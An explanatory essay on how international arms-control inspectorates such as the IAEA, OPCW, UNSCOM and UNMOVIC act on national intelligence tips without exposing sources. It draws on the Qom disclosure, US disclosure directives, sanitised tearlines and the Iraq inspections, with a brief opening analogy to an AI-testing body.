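# How international inspectorates act on national intelligence without revealing its source

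## What an intelligence tip gives away

Governments that sign an arms control treaty usually want someone to check that the others comply. Much of this work falls to international inspectorates, which have the authority to visit sites and ask questions. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Sometimes a government's intelligence service finds a violation that the inspectors have missed. That government (the supplier state) can then give the inspectorate a tip, meaning information that points to a possible violation by another state (the inspected state). A good tip can send inspectors to a building they would never have considered, but it can also show the inspected state who has been spying on it and how. An international body that tested AI systems for several governments would face the same problem once one of them gave it a tip.

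In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France had a tip of this kind. For several years their intelligence services had watched Iran build a uranium enrichment plant in tunnels near the city of Qom, on a base of the Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran had not declared the plant to the IAEA. Such a plant can make lightly enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium for bombs, and its size is a clue to which is intended. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* put the plant's size at about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That is far too few to keep a power reactor in fuel (Iran had designed its declared plant at Natanz for 54,000), but enough to make highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

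Reporters asked why the three governments had waited so long to disclose the plant. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an unnamed official answered that such a plant "could have multiple uses" early in its construction, and that they had waited until the building work left no doubt about its purpose. Over the summer the three intelligence services prepared a joint briefing for the IAEA. Then Iran, which by the officials' account had learned that the plant's secrecy was compromised, sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about a new pilot plant, and the three governments hurried. On Wednesday 23 September President Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. On Thursday the services briefed the IAEA in Vienna (another set of US talking points puts this on the Wednesday). On Friday the three leaders announced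 the plant publicly, while Russia, China and Germany received the technical details. The IAEA wrote to Tehran the same day to request access, and its inspectors visited the plant on 26 and 27 October (IAEA 2009).

So the IAEA got what one official called an "extraordinarily detailed" briefing, the other powers got as much as the three felt able to share, and the press got a summary and repeated refusals to say more.

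### The inspectorates

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Since the 1990s, according to the Carnegie Moscow Center's *Uncovering the Undeclared* (2017), the agency has also focused on undeclared activities. Its inspectors routinely visit declared sites. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, they can also visit other places at short notice. To go anywhere else, the agency must request a special inspection, and if the state refuses, the agency's board can demand that it comply.

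The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Its inspectors visit declared plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not, on another member's territory.

The UN's two Iraq commissions had a narrower task and wider powers. The Security Council created the first, UNSCOM, in 1991 after the Gulf War to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and make sure they were destroyed. UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999 and inspected sites in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The Council demanded that Iraq open any site to them immediately and without conditions, but Iraq often did not.

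International inspectors can enter a country's sites openly, and an intelligence service can't. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) calls their strengths complementary: governments let inspectors in because they regard them as legitimate, while spies are more flexible and better at picking up the first trace of something hidden. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) explains why states don't let the inspectorate do its own spying. Governments would have to agree jointly to create such a service, and each would worry that it might one day act against them. It would also be expensive. So national services do the spying, and someone has to pass their findings to the inspectorate.

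### Three things to hide

A state that supplies intelligence may want to hide that it was the supplier, how it learned what it knows, and how much more it knows. In the Qom case, the three governments deliberately identified themselves. One of the prepared answers was "The information belongs to the U.S., UK and France." But they would not say which of them had found the plant first, how they had found it, or how Iran had learned that they knew about it. A reporter asked how many other secret sites Iran had and got no answer. Even a truthful "none that we know of" would have helped Iran by revealing that any other hidden site was still undetected.

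Some of what they did release is hard to reconcile with this caution. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* stated that only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant, and that Iran had been installing the infrastructure for centrifuges earlier that year. It also included an admission that the Americans did not know which type of centrifuge would be installed. An Iranian counter-intelligence officer could use each of these details. If so few people knew about the plant, there were few to suspect. Overhead pictures don't usually show what workmen are fitting inside a tunnel, so the supplier of the intelligence probably had a better source. The admission about the centrifuge type revealed a limit of the supplier's knowledge. The three governments may have judged these details harmless, or had other sources that supported the same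 conclusions, but outsiders can't tell.

The statement that Iran had learned of the leak is even odder, because knowing what Iran had discovered about Western spying requires some insight into Iran's own security services, or at least a good guess about them. The intelligence agencies seem to have been more careful here than the White House. In the part of the prepared answers that they drafted, they answered "We do not know" to the question of why Iran had revealed the plant.

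How the three secrets are connected depends on where the tip came from. Suppose an engineer tells a foreign service that workmen are fitting out Hall 4 of a certain factory for centrifuges. The service's government passes this to an inspectorate on condition that it isn't named, and the inspectors ask about Hall 4. Even without knowing which government supplied the tip, the inspected state can list the people who knew about Hall 4, including the engineer, so keeping the supplier's name secret doesn't protect him. If the state instead learns the supplier's name but not how it got the information, the security police can search the same list for anyone who studied in that country or has a cousin there. Carnegie and Carson list expulsion, imprisonment and death as possible consequences for a human source.

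When a tip comes from an intercepted telephone call, the method tends to reveal the supplier, because few states can tap a well-protected line. Two officials might discuss a shipment on a line they think is secure, and the supplier state might pass on only the fact of the shipment, without mentioning a call. If nobody else knew of the shipment, the officials will suspect each other or the line. They must also assume that somebody has heard everything else they said on it, perhaps for years, which tells them a good deal about how much more the supplier knows. They then stop using the line, and the supplier loses it as a source.

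A satellite image may give away less than other tips, but it still shows which place the supplier chose to look at. Every government knows that satellites pass overhead, and many treaties accept them as "national technical means", a state's own tools for monitoring the others. The picture might have come from any of several governments or from a company that sells pictures, and the supplier can blur it to hide how sharp its cameras are. If an inspected state has three hidden sites and hears about only one, it learns that somebody is watching that one. It also gets a hint that the other two have escaped notice, though the supplier may be holding back what it knows.

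### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson call the supplier's predicament a disclosure dilemma, in which revealing information would help to enforce a rule but would also let others adapt in ways that harm the revealer. What they call the incrimination benefit is that exposing a rival's cheating brings pressure on the rival and may deter other would-be cheats. The adaptation cost is the harm the supplier state suffers when others change their behaviour in response.

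Countries other than the one accused can also adapt to a disclosure. Carnegie and Carson point out that if a government publishes satellite photographs of one country's hidden nuclear site, other countries with something to hide may move it underground. Disclosure can also put the evidence itself at risk, rather than the method used to collect it. During the Yugoslav wars, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders went back to the graves and scattered the evidence.

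A government faces a dilemma only if it wants to reveal what it knows and would lose something by doing so. It usually has no wish to expose a friend's cheating, and it loses little by publishing a satellite picture of a plant in a country too poor to move it. It also loses less if the secret is coming out anyway, which fits Qom rather well. Once Iran had learned that others were watching the plant and had itself written to the IAEA, there was less left to protect. American officials maintained that they had always meant to reveal the site, but when a reporter asked whether they would have done so that week had Iran not found out, an official declined to guess.

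The draft chapter sets out the supplier's choice as a decision tree. The supplier state asks three questions in order:

1. Would revealing the information help to incriminate a rival, or to clear the state itself? If not, it has no reason to reveal anything.
2. Would it do harm if everyone knew? If not, the state can publish.
3. Does an international organisation exist that can keep the details secret and also judge them credibly? If so, the state tells the organisation and nobody else. If not, then "most of the time" it stays silent.

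A state has two obvious ways to use intelligence while protecting its source, and Carnegie and Carson think both are poor. It could publish its conclusion without the details that show how it knows (sanitisation), but then other countries would have to take the word of an interested party. Or it could share the details only with its allies, who may not have enough votes to secure a decision. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear violation, but it may also need the votes of, say, Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

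The Cuban missile crisis shows how publicizing intelligence can harm later collection. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A CIA memorandum in the files of the National Security Archive (2022) records that on 23 October the agency's director got discretion over which photographs to disclose, and that he sent two officers to New York to help Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN. The pictures greatly strengthened the American case. But on 13 March 1963 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned the director that so much had been revealed about how American intelligence worked that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." On 29 March the director circulated a damage assessment, which found that the disclosures had impaired the country's ability to collect intelligence.

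An intelligence agency has every reason to see disclosure as damaging, and the lines that Carnegie and Carson quote from the two memos record a fear of Soviet adaptation more than any observed case of it. Still, the memos were internal and weren't written to persuade the public. Cuba is a bigger difficulty because it doesn't fit the decision tree well. Publishing the photographs brought a large benefit but did real harm, and no inspectorate was ready to receive them in confidence, yet the United States published them anyway. The tree allows only a yes or a no at each fork, whereas a government weighs how large the benefit and harm are. With nuclear missiles ninety miles from Florida, it will expose a source that it would protect if the threat were smaller.

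By November 1978, American officials had a fairly alarming picture of Pakistan's nuclear work. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram from Secretary of State to US Ambassador Paris* (1978) lists work on an electronic trigger for a nuclear device, experiments with shaped explosive charges, and a laboratory under construction that would include small-scale reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel). Pakistan was also trying to buy parts for a centrifuge plant. According to Carnegie and Carson, officials in Washington recognised that publishing this information would help other countries to stop Pakistan or punish it, but they withheld it. The IAEA already existed, but on Carnegie and Carson's account it became properly equipped to handle intelligence only through reforms after the Cold War, so the answer to the third question in 1978 was no.

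The silence was only public, and American diplomats did approach other governments. They planned to draw attention to Pakistan's interest in a nuclear explosive without disclosing the sensitive information that Britain had shared with them, according to the archive's summary of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Page 35 from FCO 372113* (1978). The Wilson Center describes US officials who hoped that export controls, guided by intelligence, could at least delay the programme and make it more expensive.

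The United States also had reasons to keep quiet besides protecting sources. In the U.S. Embassy Pakistan's *Achieving USG Nonproliferation Objectives in Pakistan* (1978), the ambassador advised against telling India because Pakistan would see it as collusion. That diplomatic concern would have applied equally to information from a newspaper. Another work by Carnegie and Carson, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argues that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it, so governments that care about the rule sometimes hide violations. Pakistan had also not signed the NPT, so IAEA inspectors had access only to the facilities it had separately placed under safeguards. Even if the IAEA could have kept the American file secret, it might have had no right to enter the buildings the file described. The case shows that a government will withhold this kind of intelligence, but it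 is weaker evidence that the government would have shared it with a recipient that could keep it secret.

### What the confidential channel has to do

The argument for a state taking an intelligence tip to an inspectorate holds only if all four of these conditions are met. The inspectorate must keep the tip secret, be able to check it independently, and act on it without revealing it. Other governments must also believe the resulting finding.

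Carnegie and Carson compare an organisation well designed for secrecy to a bank vault, though they allow that it can leak a little. One official told them that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He still thought the arrangement worthwhile because it kept everybody else out. This is reassuring for suppliers of intelligence in general, but not when the inspected state is one of the few that can get in, because it could then read what they supplied.

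The independent check means the inspectorate doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word. It can treat the tip as a lead, which indicates where to look but proves nothing, and then gather its own evidence to support or refute the claim. Without that check, inspectors have only an accusation they can't publish or test, from a supplier that may be mistaken or lying. Enrichment plants are at least large and stationary, and inspectors could inspect the site near Qom, which Iran called Fordow, for themselves.

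Carnegie and Carson say the organisation needs the ability to guard the information and a reputation for technical, unbiased judgement. Neither quality addresses what inspectors reveal by acting on a tip. The inspected state sees where they go, so using tips to plan inspections can expose the tip, although the draft chapter presents it as a convenience because inspectors can publish what they found and keep the tip secret. The engineer's trouble began when somebody asked about Hall 4, and secure storage could not have protected him from that. Qom was an easy case in this respect because Iran had already written to the IAEA about a new plant, so a request to visit it exposed very little that the three governments hadn't chosen to make public.

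The supplier benefits when other states believe the inspectorate's finding. If the board members from Ghana and Estonia think the inspectorate is just speaking for the supplier, its finding adds nothing to the accusation the supplier could have made by itself. They have some grounds for suspicion, because a supplier chooses which tips to hand over and will tend to choose those about its rivals. Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can judge fairly even when the information it receives is one-sided. That seems right about any single case, but it is less reassuring to a country that notices the same states keep coming under investigation. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) tests statistically, using the IAEA as its case, whether states share more once an organisation can protect what they share.

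The conditions also conflict. Inspectors who go straight to Hall 4 will collect the best evidence but expose the engineer. If they tour the rest of the factory first, he is safer, but the managers have an afternoon to clear the hall. An inspectorate that never explains why it chose a site protects the people who talk to it, but any government that dislikes its findings can ask what it is hiding.

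## How a government decides what to pass on

Someone in the supplier state has to agree to send a tip before an inspectorate can protect it, and the officials involved want different things. The service that recruited the engineer wants him to stay alive and keep reporting, while the diplomats want inspectors inside Hall 4 before the centrifuges arrive. American officials call what each agency stands to lose or gain its "equities." In the equities process, a government's agencies weigh the usefulness of releasing intelligence against the harm to its sources and methods.

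The United States has published a good deal of its procedure. The main directive is *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It dates from March 2013, but ODNI didn't make it public until October 2015, as Aftergood reported in *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). It covers international organisations of sovereign states as well as foreign governments, so an inspectorate can be a recipient. The directive and its companion documents set out who must agree to a release and on what grounds, but they don't record how officials argued over any actual tip.

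### From the agency to the inspectorate

Suppose the engineer's report has reached the CIA. As the agency that produced it, the CIA can mark the report "ORCON" (originator controlled). The marking took effect in October 1975 and, according to CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*, caused "special concern" among its users from the start. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a State Department official who receives such a report may share it with certain colleagues, but needs the CIA's permission to send it further. The official also needs permission before anyone takes "investigative, operational, or legal action" on it. This second restriction matters to an inspectorate because it wants a tip in order to investigate.

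An agency may use the marking only for certain reasons. One is that the report would let a reader identify a source, such as the engineer, whom the other side could then neutralise.

The State Department now asks the CIA for a version it can give to the IAEA. The CIA must weigh the diplomatic need against the risk to its source and should normally answer within seven working days. It must explain any refusal in writing. The department can then propose different wording, and the CIA must work with it to see whether some version would be acceptable. If they still can't agree, the Director of National Intelligence decides. The directive sets out these steps, but it is only a plausible guess that the diplomats would start the process, because an intelligence agency may also want inspectors to look at something, and a president can order agencies to share.

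ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets out the grounds for a decision. Release must bring the United States an identifiable benefit. Support for a multilateral treaty counts, so a tip for the IAEA easily meets this requirement. Officials must also be confident that the recipient will protect the intelligence about as well as the United States does, will use it only for the stated purpose, and won't pass it on without the originating agency's consent. They can ask for a counter-intelligence assessment of the recipient.

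An inspectorate with staff from dozens of countries may struggle to meet that standard. ODNI's disclosure directive allows an exception when the recipient's safeguards are probably inadequate but the expected benefit of sharing outweighs the damage from a likely leak. How often American officials have used this exception for an inspectorate isn't public.

The published criteria include a condition about passing intelligence to others, but they don't specify whether asking a question based on it counts as onward disclosure. Inspectors who ask a factory manager about a particular building reveal their interest in it, even if they never show him a document. A careful CIA officer would presumably settle beforehand what the inspectors may ask and about which buildings.

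Certain details need approval from the Director of National Intelligence himself, who may refer the question to the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials. These details include anything that would identify a source by "name, title, position, or description", and anything that would expose a secret collection activity "directly or by inference". The words "by inference" matter for the engineer because a report that omits his name but describes a meeting he attended could still lead the security police to him.

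A government needs a foreign partner's consent to pass on intelligence that the partner supplied. If the British had recruited the engineer and shared his report with Washington, the CIA could not release it without British consent, however useful the Americans thought it would be in Vienna. American diplomats observed the same courtesy in 1978 when they kept British information out of their approaches over Pakistan.

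Release officers consult their agency's lawyers, when necessary, on whether a release might break American or international law. Separate statutes govern some material. Restricted Data, a category in American law that includes the design of nuclear weapons, can go to a foreign government only under a formal cooperation agreement. A tip that explained exactly why a machined part belonged in a bomb might fall into that category. Intercepts collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs intelligence surveillance inside the United States, can go abroad only if the statute or its special court permits it.

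The number of people who must approve a release depends on what the government has already agreed with the recipient. Under ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release*, a tip that falls within a standing arrangement generally needs no further consultation. Setting up an arrangement, or adding a recipient to one, requires consultation with the director of the CIA, a foreign-policy review by the State Department's intelligence bureau, and approval from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). In a crisis, the National Security Council can set the policy and the DNI can instruct all the agencies together. The first tip to an inspectorate is therefore likely to be slow, but later tips on the same topic can be much quicker.

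Finally, the government chooses how to deliver the intelligence. American rules distinguish disclosure, which means showing or telling the recipient something without leaving a copy, from release, which means giving the recipient a copy to keep. In a disclosure, CIA officers might take a photograph to Vienna, let a senior IAEA official study it, and then take it home. Carnegie and Carson describe a range of methods, from a private briefing for a few senior officials to regular deliveries through a secure computer system. A briefing leaves less material for a spy to steal, but it also gives inspectors less to consult when they plan later visits.

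### What sanitisation removes

For the written version, the CIA would probably prepare a "tearline". The name comes from printed reports, on which a reader could tear off a less secret version below a line and pass it on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive, defines tearlines as portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. Much of the directive concerns warnings of attacks inside the United States, which may go to police officers without access to secret intelligence, but agencies also use tearlines to share intelligence with foreign recipients.

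Here is an invented report on the engineer's factory, as the CIA might hold it:

> A process engineer at the pump works, recruited in 2023 and accurate in five earlier reports, attended a meeting of six people on 10 March. The director said the workshop in Hall 4 would be ready for 164 centrifuges by the end of June. The engineer has seen workmen pour a separate concrete base for each machine and unpack frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. A satellite photograph of 20 March shows a new power line to the hall.

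A sanitised version might read:

> A pump factory in the north of the city is probably preparing a workshop for gas centrifuges. The work may be finished by mid-year. The site recently got a new power line. Earlier reporting from the same source has been accurate.

The version passed to the inspectorate omits the meeting and the figure of 164, because only six people heard it. It also omits the concrete bases and the converters, because someone had to be inside the hall to see them. It includes the power line, which anyone with a satellite picture could have noticed.

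Inspectors can still do quite a lot with this. They can list the pump factories in the north of the city, buy satellite pictures and see which one has a new power line. If the pictures also show which building the line enters, the inspectors have found Hall 4 without anyone naming it. They can check whether the state has declared any centrifuge work there, and they know roughly how long they have. But they don't know how many machines to expect, and at Qom the number of machines was the main clue to the plant's purpose. They also don't know about the meeting, so they can't question the director about it.

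Carnegie and Carson make two objections to sanitised disclosures. The practical one is that the sensitive details are often what make the information useful. A prosecutor can't draft an indictment from a bare conclusion, and peacekeepers who hear only that somebody broke a ceasefire can't check the claim or add to it. The sanitised report on the pump works has the same weakness as evidence, and no board should condemn a country based on it. It is much more useful as a lead, because inspectors need only a place and some idea of what to look for. If the CIA had also removed the city and the power line, the report would have mentioned only a pump factory somewhere in the country, and it would have been nearly worthless even as a lead. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the editor cuts.

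The political objection to sanitised intelligence is that the recipient must take an interested party's word, since the supplier has removed the details by which anyone could judge its source. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks the recipient may reasonably suspect manipulation. A foreign minister asked to vote for sanctions on the basis of the sanitised report would be right to hesitate. An inspector needs less convincing, because he has to believe only that the factory is worth a visit. He will be more selective if he has forty tips and time for ten visits.

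A note on the source's reliability can help the recipient choose. In tearlines about domestic threats, American agencies must state how credible the source is and tell recipients if that assessment later changes. The same practice would suit an inspectorate, but the supplier would be grading its own source. The inspectorate would therefore do well to keep its own record of which governments' tips had led to anything.

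Carnegie and Carson propose giving the sensitive details to an international organisation, but the American criteria suggest that it often won't get them. Identifying a source to a foreign recipient needs special approval, even if the recipient has secure storage and discreet staff. Governments therefore probably sanitise even the reports they share confidentially, though less heavily than those they make public.

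Sanitisation can also change what a report appears to mean. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, was about to present American intelligence on Iraq to the Security Council. One item was an intercepted conversation about hiding a "modified vehicle" from inspectors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) reprints comments on a draft of the speech by analysts in Powell's department. They noted that the drafters had removed a detail about the vehicle to protect sources and methods. The remaining text suggested longer-range missiles, which the UN had banned, although the evidence pointed more towards anti-aircraft missiles. The drafters may have had a good reason for the cut, but it made the evidence look more incriminating than it was. The tearline directive of 2012 requires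 the facts and judgements in a tearline to be consistent with the original report, but a recipient who never sees the original cannot check that they are.

### The statute on the United Nations

American law adds a special condition for the UN. Section 3047 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1996, bars the government from providing intelligence to "the United Nations or any organization affiliated with the United Nations", or to their officials and employees, unless the President certifies to the foreign affairs and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress that safeguards exist. The President must certify that the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Defense, has established and implemented procedures to protect the sources and methods connected to the intelligence from unauthorised disclosure, and has worked with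 the UN to ensure that those procedures are implemented.

The President can waive this requirement by certifying in writing to the same committees that providing the information is in the national security interests of the United States. He can't delegate either task. Until Congress repealed the duty in 2010, he also had to report every year on the types and volume of intelligence the UN had received.

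The Security Council created UNMOVIC, so the statute clearly covered it. It is less clear whether the statute covers the IAEA and the OPCW, because the law doesn't define "affiliated". Each has its own founding treaty, members and budget, and neither takes orders from the UN Secretary-General. But both have relationship agreements with the UN, and the IAEA reports to the General Assembly and can refer violations to the Security Council.

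The wording gives some support to each reading. "Affiliated" would add little if it covered only bodies that belong to the UN, which suggests that Congress meant to include separate organisations with formal ties to it. But the certification concerns procedures that the UN will help to implement, and UN officials in New York don't write the security rules for the inspectorates in Vienna or The Hague, which favours the narrower reading. The broader reading seems more natural, at least for the IAEA, though the text doesn't settle it.

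A cautious government lawyer would probably treat both organisations as covered and ask for a certification or a waiver. This need not delay each tip, because the certification concerns procedures and seems able to cover many reports. The statute is less restrictive than its opening words suggest, and its main effect is to make the President personally answerable to Congress for the arrangement.

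### What UNMOVIC received

When UNSCOM began work in 1991, the Americans set up a task force, staffed largely by the CIA, to exchange information with it about suspected sites. Britain had a smaller counterpart in the Rockingham cell, a unit of its Defence Intelligence Staff that gave the inspectors intelligence and studied what they brought back. The American exchange is better documented, particularly its final months. In November 2002, as UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq, President Bush directed the intelligence agencies to give them all necessary support. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later investigated how fully the agencies had complied. The agencies were working under older disclosure rules than those of 2013.

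UNMOVIC asked for detailed material on 33 sites and for site plans of another 245. The Americans could locate only 31 of the 33, and they supplied full packages on 13 and line drawings of the other 18. They produced about one site plan a day and had delivered 42 of the 245 when the exchange ended in March 2003. UN officials told the committee's staff that the missing plans had not hindered inspections.

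Between 10 and 25 people reviewed the answer to each request, but American officials said the review didn't significantly change the answers. This suggests that spies and diplomats didn't argue much over them. The drafters may have left out the sensitive details before the review began. In January the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told the agencies to give priority to intelligence they could share with inspectors immediately, which would have encouraged this.

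The Americans also offered information that UNMOVIC had not requested. They narrowed about 550 suspect sites to a list of 148 where inspectors had the best chance of finding something, and sent packages on 67 of them. Officials briefed the inspectors on 52 of these and handed over the other 15 without a briefing. The committee broke the list down as follows. The rows add up to more than 148 because some sites appear under several kinds of weapon.

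| Priority | Sites | Package sent on American initiative | Information sent at UN request | Shared only in other exchanges | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Medium | 68 | 25 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Low | 54 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 23 |
| Underground sites, unranked | 9 | 9 | – | – | – |

The CIA later explained why it had shared nothing on 44 sites. For 17 of them, it said that UNMOVIC already knew the place well or that there was nothing new to report. One site was a graveyard, and the CIA thought inspectors would not want to dig up bodies. Another was somewhere inside a large presidential compound, but the Americans didn't know where. The CIA gave no explanation for one site.

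The explanations for the other 43 don't mention protecting a source. Source protection may still have played a part, because an agency worried about a source could have kept the site off the list or sent a package without the revealing detail. Still, the reasons the CIA gave were mostly about whether it had anything useful to add.

Concern about secrecy shows more clearly in the timing of releases. CIA officials had circumstantial evidence that Iraq had penetrated the inspection process and learned of some visits in advance, so they tried to release sensitive information only when inspectors could act on it quickly. The first two packages went to the UN on 31 December, more than a month after inspections had resumed, and 22 more followed on 6 January. By 10 January the inspectors had received 16 of the 20 high-priority packages that the United States would ever volunteer. Packages on some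 medium- and low-priority sites nevertheless went out before those on high-priority ones.

In February, UNMOVIC's head of intelligence asked the Americans to stop sending site information because his colleagues in Iraq were overwhelmed. Neither side could remember the exact date, or whether UNMOVIC ever asked them to start again. The Americans sent nine more packages in March. The UN estimated that about 60 per cent of its intelligence came from the United States. UN officials told the committee's staff that they still had leads from other governments to pursue when inspections stopped.

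Tenet described this differently in public. On 11 February 2003 he told the Senate committee that the agencies had told the inspectors about every site of high or moderate value and had "held nothing back" from sites that might prove fruitful. He repeated the claim about high- and moderate-value sites the next day and in a letter of 6 March. Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, made much the same claim in a letter the same day.

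Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat on the committee, had been asking the CIA for figures since December. It refused him the list of shared sites in mid-January, then gave it to him two weeks later. In January 2004 it declassified the numbers that contradicted Tenet, and Levin (2004) presented them to the Senate in *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*. Of 105 high- and medium-priority sites, the agencies had shared nothing on 21. For some of the other 84, the CIA was counting looser exchanges between officials, many of them before 2002, and the committee's staff could not verify what those exchanges had contained. The agencies had given the inspectors full packages on only 51 of the 105 sites.

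The CIA replied that it had never claimed to have "smoking-gun information" and had chosen the sites where inspectors were most likely to find something. It argued that sending them large volumes of data they already had would not have helped. The committee concluded that the CIA had fulfilled the intent of the administration's policy and had little intelligence that inspectors could act on. But it also found that the public claims were incorrect and that the CIA's reasons for choosing what to share were subjective, inconsistently applied and poorly documented.

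Levin suspected that Tenet had a political motive, because admitting that 21 important sites remained unshared would have made it harder for the administration to end inspections and go to war. Levin acknowledged that this was speculation, and the committee's findings on information-sharing don't establish it. Tenet may have relied on a bad briefing, since the agencies kept at least five overlapping lists of Iraqi sites. Levin told Tenet at both February hearings that he was wrong. Levin couldn't cite the figures to prove it because the CIA kept them classified for almost another year, even though a count of sites would hardly have identified a source.

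## Who inside an inspectorate may see a tip

Suppose the CIA has cleared its sanitised report on the pump works and an officer has delivered it to an inspectorate. The inspectorate must now decide who receives the tip, where to keep it, who may read it, and whether to send anything back to the supplier state. A safe can protect the paper, but some inspectors must know about Hall 4 to plan a visit there, and they may have loyalties to their own countries or former employers.

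The UN's two inspectorates in Iraq handled tips quite differently. UNSCOM borrowed its staff from governments and worked closely with their intelligence services. UNMOVIC hired its own staff and let almost nobody see what the services sent.

### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

Governments lent UNSCOM nearly all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, and kept paying them. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter in the history of the inspections by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes a small office in New York with an operations unit of one officer and an Information Assessment Unit, which studied what governments and inspectors reported. Team leaders answered directly to the executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus until 1997 and then the Australian Richard Butler. The people who planned inspections also assessed the results. They knew the sites first-hand, but after 1994 they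 had little time to absorb the mass of information from outside.

Borrowing staff made sense in 1991. UNSCOM had to start work within weeks and could hardly have trained its own experts. Most people who know how to dismantle a chemical warhead or recognise a disguised missile factory work for governments or used to. Scott Ritter, who became one of UNSCOM's best-known inspectors, told the Yale Oral History programme that he had just left active service as a US Marine intelligence officer when he joined that September. He had also spent two years checking Soviet compliance with a missile treaty.

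But an inspector lent by a government works for both that government and the inspectorate. If Britain gives UNSCOM a tip and a French or Russian analyst reads it, his government may expect to hear about it. Ekeus faced a similar problem almost immediately. He told the *Washington Post* reporter Gellman (1999) that American team leaders on a 1991 inspection had reported their findings directly to Washington, and that he had stopped this.

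Other exchanges had his consent. From August 1991 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, along with its pilots. UNSCOM chose what to photograph, which was much better than waiting for a government to offer pictures, and the Americans processed the film. The arrangement also kept Washington informed of which places interested the inspectors, and American analysts could study the pictures as soon as UNSCOM could. Large inspection teams travelled through an office called Gateway, on an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way in and described what they had seen on the way out. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA and later of UNMOVIC, thought this a bad idea, and the IAEA's own teams stayed away from Gateway.

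The exchange was valuable to both sides. American intelligence officials later said that most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War came from UNSCOM's inspections or from work connected with them. A supplier that gets so much back has good reason to be generous with its tips, but also to use the inspectors for its own purposes.

### Eavesdropping through the inspectors

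Iraq was hiding material from UNSCOM's inspectors and moving it before their visits, so UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the people hiding it. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997 and picked up the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. Couriers then took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation.

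According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the *Post*'s reporting, American officials gave the relevant parts of the intercepts to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. An operation run under UNSCOM's name had collected the material, but a member state held it and decided how much UNSCOM's chairman could see. The forces that concealed the weapons also guarded Iraq's president, so the intercepts the Americans kept would have been extremely useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

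In March 1999 Gellman described a second operation, which UNSCOM's chairmen had not approved. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Its inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays and placed some of the relays near important points in the Iraqi army's microwave network, which aircraft and satellites had difficulty intercepting. The CIA told Duelfer so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere, but the Americans did not tell Ekeus or Butler. One official said the Americans had not wanted their access to depend on a multinational body. The antennas mainly collected ordinary military traffic, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps' troop rotations.

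The evidence is stronger for the scanner operation than for the hidden antennas. American officials confirmed the scanner operation in January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that they described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The United States did not admit to hiding the antennas, and the evidence for them comes from Gellman's unnamed officials and classified documents that he described. A White House spokesman said that the United States had gathered intelligence in support of UNSCOM but would not discuss whether it had kept information from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Ekeus reasonably doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. But Gellman's account is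 detailed, and the agencies involved declined to repeat their earlier flat denials, so it is probably right in outline.

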